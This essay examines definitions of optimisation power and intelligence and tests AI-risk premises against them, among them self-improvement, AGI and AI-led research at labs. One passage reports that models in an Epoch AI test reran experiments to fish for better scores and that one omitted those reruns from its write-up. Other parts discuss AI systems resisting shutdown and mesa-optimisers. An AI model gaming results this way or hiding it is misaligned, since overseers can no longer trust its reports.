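*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several ways to improve the definition, with the aim of doing for optimisation what Claude Shannon did for information. It replaces the count of outcomes with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The definition then works even when there are infinitely many outcomes, and it no longer treats likely and unlikely outcomes alike. A score of 2 bits means that the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the actual one was one in four.

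To avoid rewarding luck, the post then scores an action by the average score of the outcomes it might produce. Doing nothing still scores above zero. If someone tosses fair coins and leaves them alone, the average score is about 1.1 bits, because some tosses come out well.

A ranking also doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose one machine always produces nine heads, and another produces ten heads 70% of the time and ten tails otherwise. The first scores 6.5 bits and the second scores 7, although the second produces only seven heads on average. Anyone who values each head equally would prefer the first machine.

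A utility function could correct this, but its zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, and a good measure shouldn't depend on them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore tries measuring utility from the worst outcome. The score then depends on how much of the default expected utility is due to the achieved outcome and any others that rank equal or higher. If each head is worth one unit, ten fair coins have an expected utility of 5. The all-heads sequence contributes 10 × 1/1,024 to this total, a fraction of 1/512, so achieving it scores 9 bits.

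This version depends on the worst outcome in the list, even if that outcome can never happen. With the coins, adding an impossible and terrible outcome raises the score, although the post warns that doing so could make the score arbitrarily low. If the list includes an impossible outcome worth minus a million, ten heads scores almost exactly 10 bits, as it did when only the ranking counted. The sizes of the utilities no longer matter, which defeats the purpose of including them. According to the post, the second-best of three outcomes should score more when it is nearly as good as the best. Under this formula it always scores zero, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total.

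The post also considers an idea from the researcher John Wentworth, which converts utilities into probabilities. Each outcome receives a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. In a code designed for those probabilities, better outcomes have shorter descriptions, and each extra unit of expected utility shortens the average description by one bit, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising average description length. This removes the dependence on the worst outcome, but the number of bits depends on the arbitrary choice of unit for utility. If a head is worth one unit, ten heads beats nine by 1 bit. If a head is worth 100 units, the difference is 100 bits, though the person's preferences are the same. The post ends without a measure that takes account of utilities and avoids both problems.

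### Objections and Yudkowsky's answers

Anyone who chooses the ranking after seeing the result can make any result look like a success. Ten tossed coins always land in some sequence, and if a mind had wanted that sequence, the score would be 10 bits. The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem in a comment on *Optimization*, Yudkowsky's earlier post. Yudkowsky answered that a claim about what a mind wants should shorten the description of what happens. Stating an arbitrary sequence of ten coins as the goal takes ten bits, the same as reporting the result, so the description is no shorter. If the same sequence appears every day for a month, one statement of the goal covers the whole month. Measures of goal-directedness use a related idea.

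Yudkowsky added that most things we usefully call optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than the time between our observations, and that optimisers of the same kind often have similar preferences. This answer works well for people and for evolution, but less well for a new kind of AI system that nobody has observed for long, or one that behaves differently when it has more options.

Another commenter questioned whether a high score is evidence of an optimiser. That depends on what an optimiser would probably have done. If any optimiser in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits counts against there being one, however unlikely that result was to occur by chance.

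The definition also leaves out time and resources. Tim Tyler, a regular critic in these discussions, pointed out that the "best" algorithm by this standard is usually exhaustive search. A machine that works through the 1,024 arrangements of the coins until a bell rings scores the same 10 bits as a person who turns over the tails. Yudkowsky had proposed to treat efficiency separately, by dividing optimisation power by the resources used and calling the result intelligence. He considers evolution stupid by human standards for this reason, even though it has produced things that engineers still cannot build, such as butterflies. For an argument about risk, it may be more useful to ask what a system can achieve by a deadline than to calculate this ratio, since a system that needs a million years to outwit people does not endanger anyone alive today.

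Dividing optimisation power by resources doesn't separate ability from opportunity. Hanson asked what distinguishes Yudkowsky's notion of intelligence from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain. Other commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and so has more optimisation power than Einstein. They also described a brilliant AI that has no optimisation power because it has sensors but no way to affect anything outside itself.

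A commenter on the earlier post wrote that he might manage to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island he could make at best a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky answered that this was one reason he spoke of "optimization processes" instead of optimisers, since building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew of engineers. His answer concedes that a score for optimisation power describes a system together with its surroundings, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to compare two systems.

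Water running downhill also seems to score well. If lower positions rank as better and every position counts equally, a raindrop that ends up in the lowest thousandth of a landscape scores about 10 bits. Yudkowsky replied to the general worry about easy problems that he was not trying to measure effort, and that what is as simple as water flowing downhill for one mind may be very hard for another. Researchers had recently produced a program that played provably perfect checkers, and he thought it absurd to conclude that checkers required no optimisation. He called the program the most powerful optimiser possible for that game from its usual starting position.

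Yudkowsky did not want to call everything that reaches a predictable end an optimiser. If a coin always lands heads, there is no need to add that it wants to. Talk of optimisation is useful when people can predict the result but not the steps, so it adds little for a raindrop, whose path they can predict quite well from gravity. He acknowledged that this test depends on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict human brains in the same mechanical way and would not need to mention human goals.

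One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that nothing would ever be an optimiser to someone who knew everything. Another replied that the observer should ask how surprising the result would be if there were no optimiser, whatever they actually believe. That reply helps with the raindrop, because the default includes gravity and so the score falls to nearly zero. It is harder to apply in other cases, such as getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The default must somehow reflect that difference. A third commenter argued that finding the right default distribution "is the entire problem, basically", because it already requires knowing what makes some tasks harder than others.

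Even with a perfect default, bits would not measure difficulty. A commenter named Toby compared producing ten million binary digits in which no two neighbours differ with producing ten million that play as a pleasant song. Only all ones and all zeros meet the first condition, so producing either scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can do it. The song scores less because there are many pleasant songs. Yudkowsky answered that the uniform digits look easy to produce only because people immediately see the short program. Someone who could only submit random outputs to a tester would find them harder to produce than the song. He thought a measure of how impressive a solution is would have to build on optimisation power and would be more complicated.

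The number of bits also doesn't show how large the consequences will be. Armstrong observed in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) that we need not fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits more complicated to find than the human one but only slightly better. An argument from a high score to a large effect on the world needs a further premise about how much difference the extra bits can make to the outcome.

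### Systems that recover from disturbance

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines optimisation by how a system behaves over time, rather than by how improbable the result is. An optimising system tends to move from any of a large set of starting configurations (its basin of attraction) towards a smaller set of target configurations, even if it is disturbed along the way. One of his examples is a program that calculates the square root of two by improving a guess step by step. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still reaches the same answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong result after a change like this.

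On this definition, ten coins that happen to land heads are not an optimising system, even though they score 10 bits, because if a visitor turns one over, it stays over. A room that also contains a person who checks the coins every morning and turns any tails back to heads is an optimising system.

Flint accepts that a ball rolling into a valley qualifies, but only weakly. The ball will reach the bottom from a range of positions and speeds, but a barrier across the slope will stop it. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system cope with the barrier too. The robot also makes the system more fragile in some ways, because changing one critical bit in the robot's memory might disable it or make it push the ball uphill. A satellite in orbit doesn't qualify, because a nudge puts it in a new orbit and it has no tendency to return to the old one.

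The definition treats the physical system as a whole. A growing tree moves towards its full size and can regrow even from a stump, but no separate part of it optimises the rest. Flint also distinguishes robustness from retargetability, which is how easily a tiny change could give the system a different target. A robot is easy to retarget, a ball in a valley is not, and a tree would need the same genetic change in all its cells.

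This approach fits premise 6 better than a count of bits does, since people trying to stop a machine are a disturbance. But it provides no single number. Flint asks how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be, so a system that survives power cuts is hard to rank against one that survives lawsuits. His definition also requires a process that unfolds over time. Wentworth objected that a program could find the minimum of a function in one step, by algebra, which most people would still call optimisation.

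### The bottle cap and inner search

Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, argued that some definitions would count a bottle cap as an optimiser. Under these definitions, a system optimises for something if there is more of that thing than there would be if the system were absent or randomly scrambled. Far more water stays in a bottle with an intact cap than in one whose cap is missing or scrambled. Filan's other example was his liver. He could not earn money without it, but it would be strange to call it an optimiser of his bank balance.

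Flint answers that the bottle and its cap have no target smaller than the basin of attraction, because the water starts inside and stays there, and a molecule placed outside does not go back. He goes further on the liver and rejects the question of which organ does the optimising. A person earning money is part of an optimising system, and he thinks asking which organ optimises makes no more sense than asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

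Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* argues against the same kind of definition with the opposite kind of counterexample, optimisers that fail the test. It adapts a thought experiment about moral responsibility, in which someone chooses to do wrong but could not have done otherwise. In a simple version with the coins, Alice turns all ten to heads while Bob waits in the next room, ready to do it if she doesn't. Removing Alice would make no difference to the coins, but she is plainly optimising them.

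Filan concluded that a definition should refer to a system's internal workings, so that someone could recognise an optimiser by inspecting its program, without running it. Evan Hubinger discussed a similar concern with him on the podcast AXRP (2021). Developers use optimisation to select a model that performs well, and that model may itself optimise for a different goal from the one they used to select it. A bottle cap is also optimised by its designers, but it doesn't optimise anything itself.

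Whether optimising requires an inner search depends on how an argument uses the word. If the question is how much a system has changed the world, it doesn't matter whether the system searched for the change or followed a fixed routine. But the difference matters for predicting what the system will do in new situations. A system that compares possible actions and picks the best might find a way around a new obstacle, while a bottle cap that has kept water in for ten years will still come off when someone unscrews it. Past scores therefore give weak support to premise 6 unless there is also evidence of such a search or of recovery from many unfamiliar obstacles.

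### What a risk argument would have to specify

Two recent mathematical arguments for catastrophe treat optimisation power as an explicit quantity. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimiser as a rule that takes a power *k*, a target function and a starting distribution over states of the world, and returns a new distribution. At *k* = 0 the distribution stays the same. As *k* increases, the expected value of the target never falls, and it approaches the highest value available.

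One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the starting probability of each state by *e*<sup>*k* × value</sup> and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the target is the number of heads among ten fair coins, each coin lands heads with probability 50% at *k* = 0, 73% at *k* = 1 and 99.3% at *k* = 5. Another optimiser that fits the definition goes straight to the best state for any *k* above zero, so at *k* = 0.001 it would outperform a Boltzmann optimiser at *k* = 5. *k* therefore ranks optimisers of the same kind by strength, but it can't be used to compare different kinds.

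Cross and colleagues illustrate the danger with a railway junction that has two switches and four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. The AI system gives the first three the same values but values the crash at 1. For a Boltzmann optimiser that starts with all four settings equally likely, the expected human value is 0.5 at *k* = 0, about 0.26 at *k* = 10 and less than 0.01 at *k* = 50. The paper defines catastrophe in the limit as *k* grows without bound. To apply the result to a real system, someone would have to show that the system's *k* is large enough, and the paper gives no way to measure *k* in practice.

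Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more explicit about baselines and use two. The first is the best result an agent could expect from a policy chosen with no information about its environment or what its designer wants. An untrained robot, for example, would probably fall over. The second is the best expected result of skilfully maximising a reward function unrelated to the designer's wishes. In the cases that worry them, the second baseline is much worse than the first, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

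They also define "optimization pressure" as a parameter that controls how far an agent may depart from the uninformed policies in pursuit of its reward. Under their conditions, unlimited pressure and a poorly specified reward lead to catastrophe. But they prove that, under a mild condition, some reward function based on very little information does better than the uninformed baseline when combined with the right amount of pressure. More optimisation is not always worse, so anyone who argues that optimisation is dangerous has to say at what level the harm begins.

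Before claiming that one system has more optimisation power than another, a risk argument would have to specify:

- the outcomes it distinguishes, and the ranking or utility function it uses to score both systems;
- the default, including what everyone else would do if the system were absent;
- the time, money, computing power and access to the world that each system has;
- whether the score describes one result or an average over many situations, and which situations;
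- the obstacles each system must overcome, including deliberate opposition.

The comparison with humanity is especially difficult because humanity has no single ranking of outcomes. People want different things, and much of their effort goes into thwarting one another. Humanity would score poorly at maximising paperclips only because hardly anyone is trying to do it. If an AI system scored 50 bits on its own goal and humanity scored 30 on a different goal, we could not tell from those scores which would win a conflict.

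A more useful comparison would pick an outcome that the two sides disagree about, such as whether the system is still running in a month. The default would be a system that does nothing to protect itself while people try to shut it down by specified methods. If that system would survive one attempt in 1,024, any system that survives scores 10 bits, however capable it is, because there is no better outcome to reach. Premise 6 depends on the probability that a particular system would survive a particular attempt to stop it, which the score does not measure.

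## Testing the claim that intelligence will improve itself rapidly

Premise 2 of the classic argument is the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expresses the idea as a relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve the system further. Optimisation power here means design effort weighted by quality, not Yudkowsky's measure in bits. The effort may come from the developers, the rest of the world or the system itself. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which the system starts to supply most of this effort. After that, each improvement also adds to the effort available for the next one.

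Nobody has an independent way to measure recalcitrance, so the relation fits any result. If a company doubles its research effort and progress stays at the same speed, the relation implies that recalcitrance has doubled. It predicts something only if we specify how recalcitrance will change as the system improves, and short versions of the argument usually leave that out.

### What different assumptions about recalcitrance imply

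Suppose a system supplies all the effort to improve itself, so that effort equals its intelligence, *I*, which starts at 1. The rate of change of *I* is then *I* divided by recalcitrance.

| Recalcitrance | *I* at time *t* | *I* at time 1 | *I* at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/*I* (falls as *I* rises) | 1/(1 − *t*) | infinite | none |
| 1 (constant) | *e*<sup>*t*</sup> | 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| *I* | 1 + *t* | 2 | 11 |
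| *I*<sup>2</sup> | √(1 + 2*t*) | 1.7 | about 4.6 |

In every row, the system improves itself, and better systems put in more effort. If recalcitrance falls as *I* rises, the formula gives infinite intelligence at time 1, which means only that the assumption must fail before then. If recalcitrance equals *I*<sup>2</sup>, intelligence has no ceiling, but each further unit takes longer to gain. Going from 1 to 2 takes 1.5 units of time, from 2 to 3 takes 2.5, and from 3 to 4 takes 3.5.

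Early progress is weak evidence about which assumption is right. At time 0.5, *I* is 1.65 if recalcitrance is constant, 1.5 if recalcitrance equals *I*, and 1.41 if it equals *I*<sup>2</sup>. A noisy test could easily fail to distinguish these values, although by time 10 the highest is almost five thousand times the lowest.

Bostrom gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance around the human level. A project could buy more hardware, a system that had just learned to read well could absorb the contents of the internet, and a single missing insight might hold a system back until someone found it. These reasons are plausible for the first steps past human ability, but they are much weaker evidence of how hard improvement would be after a hundredfold gain, when the system has already read the internet.

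### The shape of the curve depends on the scale

The example also assumes that intelligence comes in units. Suppose two researchers measure the same machine, one recording *I* and the other its natural logarithm. If recalcitrance is constant on the first scale, *I* is *e*<sup>*t*</sup>, so its logarithm is *t*. The first researcher reports an explosion and the second a straight line. They will also disagree about recalcitrance. On the logarithmic scale, each further point takes the machine exponentially more effort, so recalcitrance rises steeply.

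Chess ratings show that this is a practical problem. In the usual rating system, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 100 points a year, its rating rises at a constant rate while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 a year, and neither number is the true amount of chess ability.

A claim that intelligence will accelerate is therefore incomplete without a scale and a reason for choosing it. Claims about when a system will first be able to do a specified job, or about the order in which different systems will become able to do it, don't need a scale because the date and the order are the same however intelligence is scored.

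### The proportionality premise and diminishing returns

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) states an assumption that other versions of the argument leave out. His proportionality premise is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself. At 10% per generation, the fiftieth machine is about 117 times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

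Chalmers supports the premise by pointing out that small differences in design ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design. On this view, Alan Turing's abilities were only modestly greater than an average person's, but he helped to invent the computer. Chalmers also accepts that denying the premise is a promising way to resist his argument. If the gain halves with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

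"Proportionate" also requires a scale for measuring intelligence. Chalmers partly avoids this problem because he doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. He needs only some capacity that brings other important abilities with it and amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with still more. A defender would still have to identify such a capacity. They would also have to show that it keeps amplifying itself over many generations, because the comparison with Turing covers only a small part of the range.

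In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that Chalmers and Bostrom have not supplied enough evidence that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, through growth that accelerates and continues for a long time. One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. Economists have estimated that keeping the density of computer chips doubling on schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Another reason is that when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part soon limits the whole process. Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting. This observation depends on the scale used to measure the gains, since those in chess are linear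 in rating points.

A defender of the claim can accept the figures about chips but dispute what follows from them. Chip density kept doubling because research effort grew about as fast as the difficulty did. In the case that worries people, effort would grow much faster, because a company could run each new AI system as thousands of additional researchers. The rows of the table differ on whether that growth outpaces the difficulty, and we can't infer the answer for AI software from the history of chips.

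The hypothesis Thorstad criticises is also stronger than many arguments about risk require. A system that improved tenfold in a year and then stalled would refute it, but people might still be unable to control that system. His objections do count heavily against treating unlimited growth as the default outcome.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Ngo on trusting the abstraction

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this premise in a long series of blog posts, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. It plans to keep its improvements to itself until it is productive enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

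The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's project, proposed in 1962, to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. It had not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few big insights and also thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users. He thought at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

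Yudkowsky replied that the cases differ in "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource or changes the competitor's own structure. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson was not sure he understood the term, and did not see why AI systems would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

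Much of the disagreement was about method. Hanson wanted people to test an abstraction on familiar cases before applying it to unfamiliar ones, because anybody can invent a concept that seems to make sense of the distant future. Yudkowsky thought past cases often constrain an abstraction too weakly to determine what it implies for a new case. For example, the rule that chips double in speed every two years becomes ambiguous if the chip designers are programs running on those chips. If the rule refers to calendar years, the doubling rate stays the same. If it refers to years of the designers' own experience, the next doubling takes two calendar years, the one after it takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. The historical record fits both readings, because human designers have always thought at the same speed.

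Hanson's standard is reasonable, but neither it nor Yudkowsky's example can be used to decide between two readings that agree about every past case. Evidence from laboratories where AI already does part of the designing is therefore more useful than further argument about Engelbart.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, later made a related criticism in a written conversation with Yudkowsky. He said that the early writings had focused too much on the powerful abstraction of "recursively applied optimisation" and too little on how such abstractions become messier when applied to the real world. His main example was deep learning, where AI had made great progress without improving itself, mostly through more data and computing power. He thought substantial progress was likely before any rapid self-improvement began.

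Yudkowsky answered that "the world is messy" is not a prediction unless one also says in which direction reality will depart from the abstraction. Ngo thought messiness did imply a direction, since it should make the abstraction apply less. Yudkowsky preferred to call his own argument correct but about the wrong subject. He said that self-improvement was always supposed to explain how AI could go far beyond human ability, and that large computers had provided another way to reach powerful capabilities first.

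Ngo then identified the missing premise, that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant. Without it, a correct argument about self-improvement doesn't yield a forecast about AI. Yudkowsky agreed and added that people should learn to state such premises explicitly. But he didn't think the episode gave much reason to doubt what he expected to happen after people lose control of a sufficiently smart system. Deep learning is indeed weak evidence about that stage, but it is better evidence against the idea that a single system will begin improving itself while the rest of the world has nothing comparable.

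### How much of the research AI does

By 2026 researchers could study parts of premise 2 directly, without measuring intelligence. One part is the claim that AI will supply much of the design effort. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as one of three measurements for the public to follow, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

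If the trend is real, Bostrom's crossover is approaching rapidly, but a share of the work doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If the 26% took no human time and the other 74% went no faster, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if supervision takes up much of the time saved.

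Counts of code raise the same problem. Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, explains why a large increase in code need not bring an equal increase in research. If half of a job is other work that can't be hurried or skipped, even instant coding can at most double output. Staff may use the spare coding capacity to test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

### Whether AI can complete a research project

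A self-improving system would eventually have to make discoveries without people. To test whether models can do this, the research group Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the researchers used a recent human invention for comparison. In that method, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The researchers chose models that had never seen the paper on this method and cut them off from the internet. They gave each model a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours of processor time.

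Fable 5 found no useful improvement. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described some of the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the reruns out of its write-up. If people have to check every result, AI research saves less human effort than the amount of output suggests.

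The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the paper, yet they still did not fully match its results. This suggests that the models have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. However, the test covers only one invention, and the researchers picked a human project that had succeeded. Most human projects with the same budget would probably have failed to match it too. The result is evidence against the claim that these models could already run the whole cycle of improvement unaided, but the test did not measure whether they speed up a team of people.

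### Whether progress has accelerated

METR studied that last possibility from inside Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

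Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a news site, describes the main public measurement of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. This is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests on one scale. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it calls this substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

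These figures support the part of premise 2 that says AI will speed up AI research. Some forecasters had expected much less. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The acceleration also came before AI could independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Mutual improvement between people and their tools has therefore had a larger effect here than Engelbart's experience suggests, and it began more gradually than in the story of a lone machine rewriting itself.

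METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Outsiders can't check that evidence, so the public case rests largely on the index. The figure "1.9 times as fast" depends on the index's scale, because taking logarithms of the scores would change it, although changing the size of a point would not.

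Epoch AI's own analysis of public models suggests that acceleration of this kind could instead come from a new training technique. It found strong evidence of faster progress since 2023 on three of four measures, but two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for models trained to reason at length before answering. Such a technique can speed up progress whether people or machines invented it. METR's baseline includes part of the period when reasoning models appeared, which weakens this explanation for the recent speed-up but doesn't rule it out.

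### From faster progress to an explosion

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, has tried to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers for overall progress to double. The calculation in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts capability on a scale of "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. It has three steps:

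1. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so better methods have to provide all the extra progress. If they accounted for between half and two thirds of earlier progress, they must now be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, progress grows with the square root of labour. Improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
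3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour required keeps rising. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelve times, although people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. If labour is the only effort counted, a tenfold increase in effort that only doubles the rate of progress means that what Bostrom calls recalcitrance has risen fivefold. Much of that rise would come from the shortage of computing power for experiments. The calculation therefore includes two of Thorstad's objections, that new ideas get harder to find and that bottlenecks limit progress, and still allows for a large acceleration.

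Cotra argues that the gains could compound very rapidly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This would require AI's help to grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, and the publicly available data do not show that it will. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the most direct evidence on recalcitrance.

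A single doubling of the rate is compatible with an explosion, steady growth at the new rate or a temporary burst. Repeating the measurement would help to distinguish them. If AI's help only keeps pace with the growing difficulty, the index should continue to rise at about the doubled rate, whereas an explosion requires the rate to keep increasing. The index's tests would have to stay hard enough for long enough to show the difference, and Anthropic's models are already close to the top score on more and more of them.

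## Choosing a definition of general intelligence

Premise 1 of the classic argument is that AI will match people across the whole range of mental work. Many researchers call AI that can do this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A combined index of test scores can't show whether a system is AGI, because the index rises even if the system improves on only a few tests. Researchers have proposed several definitions meant to capture breadth as well as skill, and the same system can satisfy one but fail another.

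### Success in every computable environment

The most abstract definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. Informally, they describe intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula makes this exact:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ in E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
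- μ is an environment, a rule that determines what the agent observes and how much reward it receives.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.
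- Σ means adding up the results for all the environments, and Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there are only two environments. One is a game that rewards the agent for pressing a different button each time. Its shortest program is 3 bits long, so its weight is 1/8. The other is a card game whose shortest program is 10 bits long, so its weight is 1/1,024. Real programs would be longer. Agent A is slightly better at the button game, and agent B is far better at the card game.

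| | Reward in button game | Reward in card game | Score | Score with lengths swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0751 | 0.0131 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0634 | 0.1130 |

Agent A has the higher score, because even perfect play at cards would add less than 0.001. But the length of a program depends on the reference machine, the computer that runs it. On a machine with the card game built in, that game might take 3 bits to describe and the button game 10. Agent B would then score more than eight times as much as agent A. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the choice of machine can change the order of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple, but they had no fully satisfactory way to choose the machine.

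The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for preferring the simple pattern. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The objection matters because, as the example shows, the weights can count for more than a very large difference in skill.

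Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To find the shortest program for an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent on a random sample of programs instead. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on approximating the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and found that building a practical test from it was not straightforward.

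The definition captures breadth. Deep Blue scores lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked, because the program can learn a little in almost any environment. But the definition is of little use for premise 1, since nobody knows what a person would score. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because human brains specialise in information from the human senses.

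The measure seems poorly suited to premise 6. An agent with a very high score would succeed in most simple environments, whatever they rewarded, but a program describing a company or an army would be extremely long, so success in one would hardly affect the score. The measure is also no help with premise 3, because it shows how well an agent collects the reward that a tester supplies, and an agent could do that without having any goal of its own.

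### Learning new skills from little experience

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can give it as much skill as they like through built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well must have used a general ability to learn, since nobody is born knowing the game, but a chess program may owe its skill to the intelligence of its programmers.

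Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The definition takes account of the range of tasks, how unfamiliar they are to the system, how much knowledge it started with and how much experience it needs. Suppose two programs with the same initial knowledge reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 50 rounds and the other after 5 million. Under this definition, the first is more intelligent. If the first program had instead started with a built-in strategy guide, the comparison would have to allow for that.

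Chollet designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), that require only the kind of basic knowledge people seem to be born with. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that every leading model tested when ARC-AGI-3 launched scored below 1%. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, now lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on its leaderboard, *Results*, at 98.5% on the first version, 95.8% on the second and 100% on the third.

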